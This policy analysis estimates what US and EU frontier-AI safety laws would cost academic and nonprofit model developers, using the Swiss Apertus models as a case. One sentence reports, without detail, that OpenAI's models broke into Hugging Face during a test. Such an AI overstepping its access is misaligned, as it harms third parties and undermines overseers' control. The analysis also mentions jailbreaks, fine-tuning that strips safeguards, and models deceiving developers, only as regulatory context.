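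If a lab is certain to release a model, a thief who steals it a month early gains only a month, and the money spent on securing it may be wasted. But the tests may show that the model is too dangerous to publish. The lab would then be holding a model it had never prepared to protect, and would have to pay for security indefinitely or delete the weights. The case for protecting a model before release therefore depends largely on how likely the tests are to change the lab's mind. That likelihood is small for a model less capable than others already available for download.

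The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, follows similar reasoning. It exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download, and for other models the commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights. An academic developer that signed the code could often qualify for the exemption as long as its models were less capable than the best open ones. SB 1047 had no such explicit exemption, so a university would have had to argue that less security was "appropriate" for its model.

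### Costs that do not shrink with the model

Much of this cost is the same for a small model as for a large one. A university needs a security plan, a team on call, staff training and outside tests of its defences whether the model has 70 billion weights or a trillion. Other costs, such as screening and software licences, grow with the number of people who have access. Only the cost of protected hardware grows with the size of the training run.

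Limits on outgoing data are more restrictive for smaller models. At four bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 35 gigabytes, so RAND's limit of 1% of the model's size a year allows only about 40 kilobytes an hour, a tenth of the rate in its example. RAND notes that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

The table compares two of the earlier estimates with the rental cost of compute. Neither estimate comes from an AI developer. Pittsburgh's first-year cost is for protecting defence-related data, and the SL3 column covers only salaries and overhead for 24 people.

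| Training run | Compute cost | Pittsburgh's first-year cost as a share | One year of an SL3 team as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Apertus run, at $2 per hour | $12 million | 7% | 40% |
| 10^26 FLOP on Blackwell chips, at $2 per hour | $56 million | 1.4% | 9% |
| 10^26 FLOP on H100s, at $3 per hour | $208 million | 0.4% | 2% |

Universities fall below the American threshold, so the first row does not apply to them. They may not stay below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP for much longer, because Apertus 1.5 is already close to it. Above that threshold, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on. The Swiss team could therefore have to consider weight security years before any American university, with a much smaller computing budget over which to spread the cost.

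## The cost of testing, audits and reports

Apart from security, the duties that apply before anything goes wrong mostly take staff time. Researchers test the model, lawyers read the statute, and administrators file documents and keep them for years. No academic developer is known to have done this work under a US frontier law, so most of the figures below come from defence contracting, product regulation and a federal reporting rule that never took effect. At the $200,000 a year assumed above for a security specialist, an hour of staff time costs about $100.

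SB 1047 would have required more of this work than the state laws that followed it. The table compares SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it in 2024, with SB 53, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

| Step | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, revenue up to $500 million | SB 53, revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Before training, reviewed yearly | None | Published framework, reviewed yearly |
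| Risk tests | Before release, recorded so that others can repeat them | None | Those the framework promises, summarised at release |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Statement signed by a senior officer | Within 30 days of release, then yearly | None | None |
| Summary of risks from internal use | None | None | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
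| Incident report | 72 hours, including some near misses | 15 days, mostly for actual harm | The same |
| Anonymous channel for staff | Yes, including contractors | None | Yes, for staff who manage serious risks |

New York and Illinois have the same two tiers as SB 53 but a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Illinois also requires a yearly audit for large developers. A nonprofit lab would usually be in the middle column, and a big research university in the last one because of its revenue.

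### A protocol before there is a model

SB 1047 listed nine requirements for a safety and security protocol. Among other things, the protocol had to set out a testing procedure, explain how the tests allowed for changes that other people might make to the model, and state when the developer would shut the model down. The developer also had to name senior staff to enforce the protocol, publish a redacted copy, send that copy to the Attorney General, and publish a new one within 30 days of any material change. An academic team would have had to write the protocol before it had a model to test, and possibly before it knew how much supercomputer time it would get.

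The nearest published cost estimate is for a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls its own work. Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated in a 2021 study for the European Commission that a company making high-risk AI products would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A protocol for one model is narrower, so the estimate is probably too high for a university. A university could also adapt the frameworks that SB 53 now requires large companies to publish, few of which existed in 2024.

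### Tests that other people can repeat

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. As far as reasonably possible, they would also have had to record the tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure. Researchers ordinarily keep such records, and the Apertus team published its evaluation code along with its model. But records of attempts to get weapon-making advice from a model should not be put online. The bill would have required developers to keep these records without publishing them, so a university would have needed restricted storage.

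Running automated tests is cheap. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a 2025 project led from Princeton, ran nine models through nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. Those benchmarks measured ability at tasks such as coding, not danger. Most of the cost of safety testing is paying the people who design the tests and judge the answers.

The Swiss team's work gives an idea of what academics can do with their own staff. *Apertus* describes how the team ran standard benchmarks for bias, toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model can be led into harmful behaviour, the 70-billion-weight model scored 31.9%, against 22.5% for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and 38.8% for Meta's Llama 3.3. Team members then tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in languages with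 little online text. They found room for improvement but nothing that would have justified delaying the release. The team acknowledged that one multilingual safety benchmark covered only 12 languages, while the training data included more than 1,800.

The contributions list has fewer than 20 people under evaluation, a category that includes ordinary performance tests, and most of them also worked on other parts of the project. The list does not record time, but assuming each person spent a month on evaluation, the work would have cost about $300,000 at the rate above.

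HarmBench measures whether a model complies with a harmful request. SB 1047 would also have required developers to judge whether the answer gave real help towards a catastrophe. That judgment takes biologists, chemists and security specialists. A large university may well employ them, but a small nonprofit lab would have to hire them.

The other addition was testing altered versions of the model. The Apertus team points out that further training can undo any safeguard in an open-weight model, so it did not try to make its model resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). It relied more on filtering the training data and left protection against jailbreaks to whoever runs the model as a service. A protocol under SB 1047 had to describe in detail how testing assessed the risks of later modification. To comply, the team would probably have had to fine-tune its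 own model as an attacker might and then repeat the dangerous-capability tests. The extra computing would cost little, but the specialists would have to do their work twice.

The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. A university with a model behind the frontier therefore could not have avoided most of this work by pointing to a more capable open-weight model from Meta, if that model was itself covered. The university would have had to compare its model with search engines, textbooks and smaller models.

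### The yearly audit

From January 2026, SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed each step the developer took to comply, examined its internal controls and signed a report, which the developer would have had to publish in redacted form. The state would have had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits. During the first year, auditors would have had only the field's few "best practices for auditors" to follow.

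Defence contracting again gives the closest prices. If a yearly AI audit cost as much as one of the cybersecurity certifications described above, it would cost $100,000 by the Defense Department's estimate or $320,000 by the University of Pittsburgh's. That is 0.2% to 0.6% of the $56 million that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost on Blackwell chips at $2 an hour. An AI audit could cost more than a certification because the auditor would have to decide what a sound safety test looks like, whereas defence assessors check 110 known requirements. It could also cost less, because the auditor would examine one project rather than a computing environment that many projects share.

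The bill's wording made the audit more burdensome for open-weight developers than for companies. It required a yearly statement of compliance only while the model remained in use or available, but it set no such end date for the yearly audit. A company that replaces its covered models every year or two would owe the audit anyway, and one audit could presumably cover them all. A university might train a single covered model on a three-year grant and then owe an audit every year after the money ran out. Over ten years, at the prices above, the audits would cost between $1 million and $3.2 million.

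The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September to address opponents' concerns. Illinois is therefore the only state where a university could be required to have an audit, and only if it counts as a large developer there.

Such a university would have few auditors to choose from. The organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models for severe risks include METR, a nonprofit in California, Apollo Research in London and the British government's AI Security Institute. They mainly study what models can do, rather than certify that developers followed a statute. Accounting firms know how to certify compliance but have less experience with the models. When the Illinois audit duty starts in 2028, every large developer it covers will need an auditor at about the same time, and a university would compete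 for one with much richer companies.

Two California laws of 2026 concern those who test and audit AI. SB 813, the McNerney bill that some scholars supported in 2025, covers voluntary testing, so it imposes no cost on universities. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before selling their services. A public register would make it easier for a university without industry contacts to find an auditor, though auditors may raise their fees to cover the cost of enrolling.

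Universities could also supply testing and audits. Many of the people who know how to test models are professors and doctoral students, and the new centre at Binghamton University will help New York review companies' frameworks. Faculty could hardly audit their own university independently, but two universities might audit each other's projects for less than a commercial firm would charge. Illinois would at least rule out an auditor with a financial interest in the developer, which could exclude a partner in the same training project.

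### Who signs, and who is still there

SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer, "or a more senior corporate officer", to sign the yearly statement of compliance. Most universities have no one who fits that description well. A chief information officer runs the campus network and a vice president for research oversees the laboratories, but neither directs work on a professor's model. The president is senior enough but is less likely than either to know what the tests measured.

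The signed statement had to include an assessment of the harms the model could reasonably cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. The officer also had to describe how they had verified compliance, which materials they had reviewed and which tests supported the conclusion.

University officials already sign grant applications and certify compliance for laboratories whose work they could not do themselves. They rely on the lead researcher's assurance and on committees such as the one that reviews work with dangerous organisms. A university could set up a similar committee for a large model. If six members each gave it one week a year, their time would cost about $24,000, much less than the audit. Persuading a careful official to sign something with no precedent would take longer than setting up the committee.

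Staff turnover is a more lasting problem. SB 1047 defined the developer as the person that carried out the initial training, which in a grant-funded project would normally be the university that employs the staff. If the lead professor moved to another university, the old one would keep the duties but lose much of the knowledge, and it would lose more as doctoral students graduated. About 100 people at ten organisations are listed as contributors, advisers or leaders for the first Apertus model, and after a few years it would be hard to reassemble those who ran a particular test.

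But the developer would have had to keep the protocol, audit reports and test records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Weights posted for public download can stay available indefinitely. A university would need a central office to hold the records, since a laboratory's shared drive is rarely maintained after the laboratory closes.

### Periodic reports

The US Commerce Department has made the most direct estimate of what frontier reporting costs. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from anyone in the country who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or ran a very large computing cluster. The bureau estimated that reporting would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and it expected no more than 15 companies to pass the thresholds. If all 15 had reported, each would have spent about 333 hours, or $33,000,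 a year. If only five had, each would have spent 1,000 hours, or $100,000. The proposal was based on a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked.

The estimate covers only reporting. The rule would have required developers to disclose the results of safety tests they had run, but not to run any. The estimate also assumes that filers are companies whose legal departments already deal with the bureau, so an academic team filing for the first time might take longer.

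Large developers now have a similar quarterly duty under two state laws. In California, they send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the same duty in New York, where the summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A university may find internal use harder to describe than a company would, because the people using an unreleased model might be a few hundred students in a dozen departments rather than teams it can list.

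At release, SB 53's lower tier requires a page of facts that a competent researcher could assemble in an afternoon. Most academic teams already publish more than that. The requirement applies again to each substantially modified version.

### Incidents within 72 hours, and the anonymous channel

An incident report can be short. California's reporting form has to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The cost comes from recognising an incident and having someone ready to report it.

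SB 1047 defined incidents broadly. Theft or inadvertent release of the weights, or unauthorised access to them, counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and so did a critical failure of the controls. A student who copied unreleased weights to a personal laptop might have triggered the reporting requirement. The developer had to report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. A lab that discovered an incident at 5 p.m. on the Friday before a holiday would have had to report it by 5 p.m. on Monday.

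California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident and uses a narrower definition. Unauthorized access to the weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The main exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. New York uses the same narrower definition but keeps the 72-hour deadline. In both states, developers must report an imminent danger to life to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours.

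Universities with defence contracts already have to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, so many have a security office that can be reached at weekends. Their added cost is mostly training that office's staff to recognise an AI incident. An independent nonprofit lab may have no such office, in which case it would have to put researchers on call or pay an outside service.

SB 1047's anonymous channel would also have been a modest addition at most universities, which run hotlines for reports of fraud and misconduct. The bill required monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to officers and directors who were not implicated, and records kept for seven years. It also covered contractors' staff and unpaid advisers who worked on a model's risks. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small group. Apertus had a core team of 17, and a complaint about one safety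 test could have come from only a few of them. A hotline also doesn't change doctoral students' dependence on their supervisors for recommendations.

### What the Swiss team did for the EU AI Act

The Apertus models are the clearest case of academic developers doing paperwork under a law on general-purpose AI. The EU AI Act spares providers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. These providers must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data on a European Commission template.

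Providers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to help show compliance. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) lists its three chapters as transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains that signatories keep an up-to-date copyright policy in a single document, and that the code does not cover the training-data summary. The Swiss team did not sign, but published its own document on how it addresses the code's subject matter. It therefore had to write a policy but did not take on a signatory's commitments.

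The summary for the second generation, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), is eight pages long. It gives the amount of text (17 trillion tokens) and ranges for images and audio, and describes 18 large datasets and their licences. It also explains how the team handled websites that refuse AI crawlers and how it removed toxic material. Someone with good records could probably complete such a form in a few days. The model reached the EU market on 14 July 2026, before its technical paper appeared, and the team last updated the summary on 17 July.

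Most of the effort went into preparing the data so that the team would have good answers for the form. The team took the million English and million non-English web domains that contributed the most text, collected the crawling rules of every site still reachable in January 2025, and deleted the text of any site that blocked at least one of the listed AI crawlers. It also deleted those sites' text from older copies of the web going back to 2013. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. The team also trained classifiers to find toxic text in nine languages, and replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and similar details with markers.

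Excluding text from sites that had opted out seems to have done little harm to model performance. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without that text and found no significant gap. Its tests were at academic scale, and the gap could widen if more sites opt out.

The team also excluded about 2% of tokens from the training objective to stop the model from reciting its sources word for word. This cost less than about $240,000, or 2% of the first run's $12 million rental value, because the excluded tokens still gave the model context for learning the others, and smaller test models trained this way performed about as well as ordinary ones.

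The project's contributors also include two legal advisers from Vischer, a Swiss law firm, who wrote a separate assessment of training data under Swiss law. No public figure is known for the hours or money that any of this took. Still, the example shows that about 100 academics, with outside legal help, could meet the EU's lighter duties while training a model.

The second round shows how reuse saves work and where it goes wrong. The team kept the same code and the same list of crawling rules from January 2025, although some of the new data dated from as late as April 2026, so sites that opted out in between might still be in the training data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which grades these summaries, gave the first one 92.9% for transparency, its highest score until then (AIAL, 2026). In AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the score fell to 54.2%, a C, mainly because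 the team had ticked a box to say that it used web crawlers but gave no details. Adding the missing paragraph might have taken an hour once someone noticed the omission.

Some duties continue after release. In *Apertus 70B 2509*, the information sheet for its first model, Swiss AI told users to check for a filter that would remove personal data from the model's output when people asked for deletion, but no filter was available. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* replaces that plan with new weights, released at least twice a year, that will reflect such requests. People make these requests under data-protection law, so they would exist without any AI statute. But twice-yearly releases would multiply the paperwork under a law like SB 53 if each one counted as a substantially modified model.

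The larger increase in obligations would come at 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the Apertus models are approaching. Above it, the team would lose the open-source exemption unless it persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. It would then have to provide full technical documentation, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. Its current safety tests would be a start, but it would have to justify more fully its decision not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks.

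### Records that outsiders can request

A state university has to release many of its documents to anyone who asks, and safety documents can contain information that nobody should publish. SB 1047 exempted from California's Public Records Act the protocols and audit reports that a developer disclosed to the Attorney General. It did not expressly protect the university's own copies, its test records or its yearly statement. SB 53 similarly protects incident reports and risk summaries once the state has them.

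The act has a general exception that lets an agency withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. An agency that uses it needs a lawyer to read and redact the documents, and may have to defend the redactions in court. Private universities and nonprofit labs generally avoid this cost, because public-records laws do not usually apply to them.

The universities with this problem are also the most likely to fall outside the safety laws, because a state university may not count as a "person" under them. A state university that followed the rules voluntarily would create the same sensitive files but could not rely on exemptions written for legally required reports.

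## Liability and insurance

SB 1047 relied on the threat of liability and did not require developers to buy insurance. If a developer broke the bill's rules and harm followed, California's Attorney General could have sued for penalties and damages. California's and New York's current laws set smaller penalties and do not provide for damages. Some scholars now want developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, but insurers in 2026 offer only a small fraction of the coverage this would require.

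### Penalties and damages

SB 1047 capped its main civil penalty, for violations tied to harm or an imminent threat, at 10% of the price of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a $100 million training run, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. They could not have been lower for a newly trained model, because the bill covered such models only if their training compute cost more than $100 million. The bill valued compute at cloud prices, so a university that trained on donated chips or a national supercomputer could have owed a penalty based on money it never spent.

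The current laws use fixed amounts instead. The table compares them with the $1.2 billion that the University of Pittsburgh spent on research in fiscal 2024 and with a hypothetical nonprofit lab's annual income of $100 million.

| Maximum penalty | Share of Pittsburgh's research spending | Share of the nonprofit lab's income |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation: $10 million | 0.8% | 10% |
| SB 1047, later violation: $30 million | 2.5% | 30% |
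| SB 53, each violation: $1 million | 0.08% | None: revenue below $500 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | 0.25% | None: revenue below $500 million |

The current fines are smaller, but a large university could more easily incur one. Under SB 1047, publishing a safety protocol a month late would have brought no civil penalty unless the delay led to harm or a threat. According to IRMI, New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework, even if nobody is hurt.

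Under SB 1047, damages were a bigger risk than penalties. The bill did not cap damages, and it also allowed punitive damages. A critical harm could mean $500 million in damage, fifty times the $10 million penalty. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its protocol compared with those of "developers of comparably powerful models", which for a university would have meant companies such as OpenAI and Google.

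The bill would also have restricted the usual ways of limiting liability. Open-weight licences normally disclaim liability, but the bill would have voided contract terms that waived liability for a violation. A court could also have held affiliated organisations jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would have left a judgment unpaid. A university could therefore have been held liable for a training run it had put in a separate nonprofit with no money.

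Victims cannot sue under the RAISE Act, but they could still sue a model's developer for negligence. Negligence law has no compute threshold, so a university that fine-tunes a small model already faces some liability risk. A victim would have to prove that the university's carelessness caused the harm.

### Proposals for stricter liability and compulsory cover

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would go further than SB 1047 by imposing strict liability on developers above 10^26 FLOP. They would have to pay for catastrophic harm, including 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. The bill would also impose civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for disruption of critical infrastructure, but it would not require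 insurance.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of the bill, lists universities as exempt, but the bill exempts a university only if it did not develop the model that caused the harm. A university or nonprofit lab that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would be liable like a company. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or altered version for five years after release.

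One clause could make this liability harder to insure. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer. According to the summary, the clause protects small businesses that sign one-sided contracts with AI companies. Read literally, it would also void ordinary liability insurance, since the insurer promises to indemnify the developer. A court would probably avoid that reading, but a lab seeking insurance would want the wording fixed.

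Other proposals would make insurance compulsory. According to Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry insurance, as nuclear operators must. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large US power reactor must carry about $500 million in private cover. The act also provides public indemnity for university research reactors. Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubts that the nuclear rules would transfer easily to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses.

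In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that insurers take over much of the work of outside auditors. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can shop for a lenient one, but an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims. Weil would have the government set the minimum cover but doesn't name an amount. Each policy would cover a developer's whole operation for a year, and the insurer would reassess it after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish weights. A university might then pay for insurance and safety assessment together instead of buying a separate audit.

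In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, prefers an insurance mandate limited to catastrophic risks. He would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. His mandate would not accept a "pure captive", an insurer that an organisation owns and uses only to cover itself. Such an insurer puts no outsider's money at risk, so no outsider has a reason to check the developer's work.

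A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for any damages the responsible firm could not pay. Its advocate expects this to make companies watch each other more closely. A university or nonprofit lab included in the group could have to pay for a disaster at a company many times its size. If ten developers split a $10 billion shortfall equally, each would owe $1 billion, ten times the yearly income of the nonprofit lab in the table. A small lab would owe less if shares were based on compute or revenue.

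Some legislators have proposed reducing liability instead. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from the enacted SB 315, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would have benefited academic labs, which could have avoided a ruinous lawsuit by writing two documents, but victims would have had no claim against a merely careless developer.

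An insurance mandate also depends on liability law. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told the panel convened by Governor Newsom that insurance without liability would not make companies bear the costs they impose. A developer that can't be sued successfully has little to insure against, so a mandate added to SB 53 would rely on ordinary negligence law.

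### What insurers offer in 2026

Many insurers are excluding AI from organisations' existing policies. Since January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies when someone's use of generative AI leads to physical harm, damaged property, or what insurers call personal and advertising injury (libel, for example), according to the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

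Insurers that file AI exclusions can choose whether to apply them, and not all do. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, names AIG and Chubb among the insurers with this option. It also reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes such exclusions. Universities that never train a frontier model still have reason to read their renewals carefully, because an exclusion for generative AI could also apply to a campus chatbot or a small fine-tuned model.

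A few specialist insurers sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, each offer up to $50 million. These policies are mostly designed for businesses that use AI. Munich Re's, for example, pays when a model performs worse than agreed, rather than compensating third parties for a catastrophe. The largest known cover for a frontier developer is OpenAI's, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025 to be up to $300 million, less than the $500 million of cover for a nuclear reactor.

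Large AI developers cannot buy the insurance cover they want, even if they have the money. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning, made as it prepared to go public, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives a more optimistic long-run forecast. If the industry builds specialised institutions for catastrophes, it predicts, those costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity.

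There is no known published premium for insuring a frontier developer. If an insurer estimated a 1% yearly chance of paying out a full $50 million policy, it would have to charge at least $500,000 a year to cover expected claims. The premium would also have to include the insurer's own costs, its profit, and the extra that insurers charge when they are unsure of a risk. The 1% is only an illustration, because insurers have no record of such losses to base a real rate on.

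Policy conditions could be a greater obstacle for academics than price. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. A university that publishes a model's weights can't declare one purpose for every user, and nobody can fully explain how a large language model produces its answers.

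Testudo's policy is "claims-made", which generally means that it pays only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force. A university might therefore have to keep paying premiums after its grant ended, as with SB 1047's yearly audits. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, that would mean paying for at least five years after release, plus the time victims had to sue. At the illustrative $500,000 a year, five years would cost $2.5 million.

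### Who could pay a judgment

State universities have the most legal protection. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a state for damages only as far as the state allows, and many public universities share that immunity. In 1997 the US Supreme Court held that the University of California kept its immunity in federal court even though the federal government had agreed to cover its costs in the case. California allows many injury claims in its own courts, but state law bars punitive damages against public bodies. The university would therefore not have owed punitive damages under SB 1047 even if it had counted as a "person".

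Illinois generally limits injury awards against its state universities to $2 million per claimant, but the limit doesn't cover private universities such as Northwestern. It would protect state universities less in a disaster with many victims, because 1,000 claims of $2 million would total $2 billion.

Large public universities also insure themselves. The University of California covers many of its own risks through a captive insurer called Fiat Lux. Trout's ban on pure captives could prevent a university from meeting a mandate this way, so it would have to buy outside cover as well.

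Private universities have less immunity than public ones and more to lose. Stanford's endowment was worth about $37.6 billion in August 2024. At a typical 5% payout, it would provide about $1.9 billion a year, and a $500 million judgment would take roughly a quarter of that. Stanford could survive the loss, although donors have restricted much of the money to particular purposes. The same judgment could take half of a $1 billion endowment. A few states still shield charities. Massachusetts generally limits their liability for negligence in charitable work to $20,000, which could protect Harvard or MIT from a claim under that state's law.

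Many private universities already buy liability cover from United Educators, an insurer owned by its member schools and colleges. Such an arrangement for AI would resemble the mutual that Trout recommends. But most members will never train a large model, and they would have to agree to share the risk of the few that do.

An independent nonprofit lab may have neither immunity nor an endowment, and so could be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay what a court might order. A judgment could at most close such a lab, and its published weights would remain in circulation afterwards. Even a claim for harm far short of a catastrophe could be more than it could pay. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute, which equals a year's income for the nonprofit lab in the table. By September OpenAI had not agreed,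 according to Allen.

### Whether a mandate would shut academics out

The case for compulsory insurance is that liability alone gives a judgment-proof lab too little financial reason to be careful. A lab is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Suppose a lab has $20 million in assets and its model has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the lab's expected loss is only $200,000 because it can lose no more than its assets. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $1 million on a precaution that would remove the risk. If it had to insure the full $500 million, the premium would be at least $5 million without the precaution and far less with it, so taking the precaution would save the lab money.

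This works only if insurers sell enough cover. With a $50 million policy, the insurer's expected payment is $500,000 and the lab's own expected loss is still $200,000. The $700,000 total is less than the cost of the precaution. In this example, the precaution pays for itself only if cover exceeds $80 million.

The insurer also has to recognise that the precaution works. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, doubt that insurers can model AI risks accurately or persuade customers to reduce them. Their doubts are based partly on cyber insurance, where, according to Allen's summary of their research, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and seldom enforced strict security requirements. Trout replies that insurance can reduce harm overall, but only in a well-designed market. Several of the problems he wants insurance to correct, such as the race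 for market share and overconfident founders, are much less typical of universities. Inability to pay, however, is at least as much a problem for small nonprofit labs as for startups.

Weil argues that the cost would be manageable, because an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for compute can afford premiums in proportion to its risks. He says the system is working if a company cannot afford its premium. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* makes the related argument that liability could reverse a decision to release a model only if the developer thought the risk too high.

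Both arguments assume that the developer receives most of the benefit from its model. A company can charge users, but a university that publishes weights gives most of the value away. If a release were worth $20 million to other researchers and $1 million to the university, and the expected harm were $5 million, society would gain. But a university that had to pay a $5 million premium would keep the weights private. This is a good reason for a funder to pay the premium, but not for victims to go uncompensated.

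An insurance mandate would exclude academics altogether if no one would insure them. Allen warns that many companies will treat an activity they cannot insure as if it were illegal, and under a mandate it would be. A lab that insurers refused would have to stop, whether they refused because its model was dangerous or because they had no way to price open weights. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated AI market to develop, as it did for cyber risks. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and an academic developer could reach 10^26 FLOP as early as 2028.

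## The total cost, and who in the institution pays it

The high total is more than eight times the low one, and security accounts for most of the gap. The SL3 team and the idle machines make up $13.4 million of the $17.3 million. If the consortium could satisfy the law by describing the security it already had, as SB 53 seems to allow, the plan, tests and reports would cost between $0.6 million and $1.4 million, or 1% to 3% of the compute bill. The yearly audits in Illinois would raise that share to between 2% and 4%.

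On older H100s at $2 an hour, compute would cost $139 million, enough for SB 1047 to have applied. The total cost of the safety obligations would then be 1.5% of the compute cost at the low end and 19% at the high end.

The budget leaves out some costs, such as any fees regulators charge, because nobody has published a price for them. Under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, a new state division would have charged enough in fees to cover its own costs, including a fee for filing each certification, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York and Illinois also make large developers share the cost of running their laws. The budget also covers only three years, but some duties would continue for as long as the weights stayed online.

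A consortium with a fixed budget of exactly $56 million would do better to plan a training run below the threshold from the start. If it paid even the low total from that budget, the remaining $54 million would buy about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the threshold, so the consortium would have paid for duties it no longer owed.

*White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026) describes a proposed rule on federal grants that would leave negotiated indirect cost rates alone but tell agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal". A university that raised its rate to pay for a secure machine room could lose grants as a result. The rule would also require an agency's approval before grants could cover some costs, such as journal subscriptions.

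A stopgap spending law blocks the rule until 11 December 2026, according to Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming*. What happens after that depends on the 2027 spending bills. As of 19 November, when negotiations were still open, the Senate's versions would keep the rates universities had negotiated by fiscal 2024 but would not block the rule itself, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

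University associations have proposed a replacement, the Fiscal Accountability in Research (FAIR) model, which would account for overhead more precisely and phase in over two years. It might let a university charge for AI compliance more openly. The budget office has said that FAIR could raise payments to large organisations without making the system simpler. COGR's older suggestion, to exempt certain compliance costs from the 26% cap, is narrower and would help more directly.

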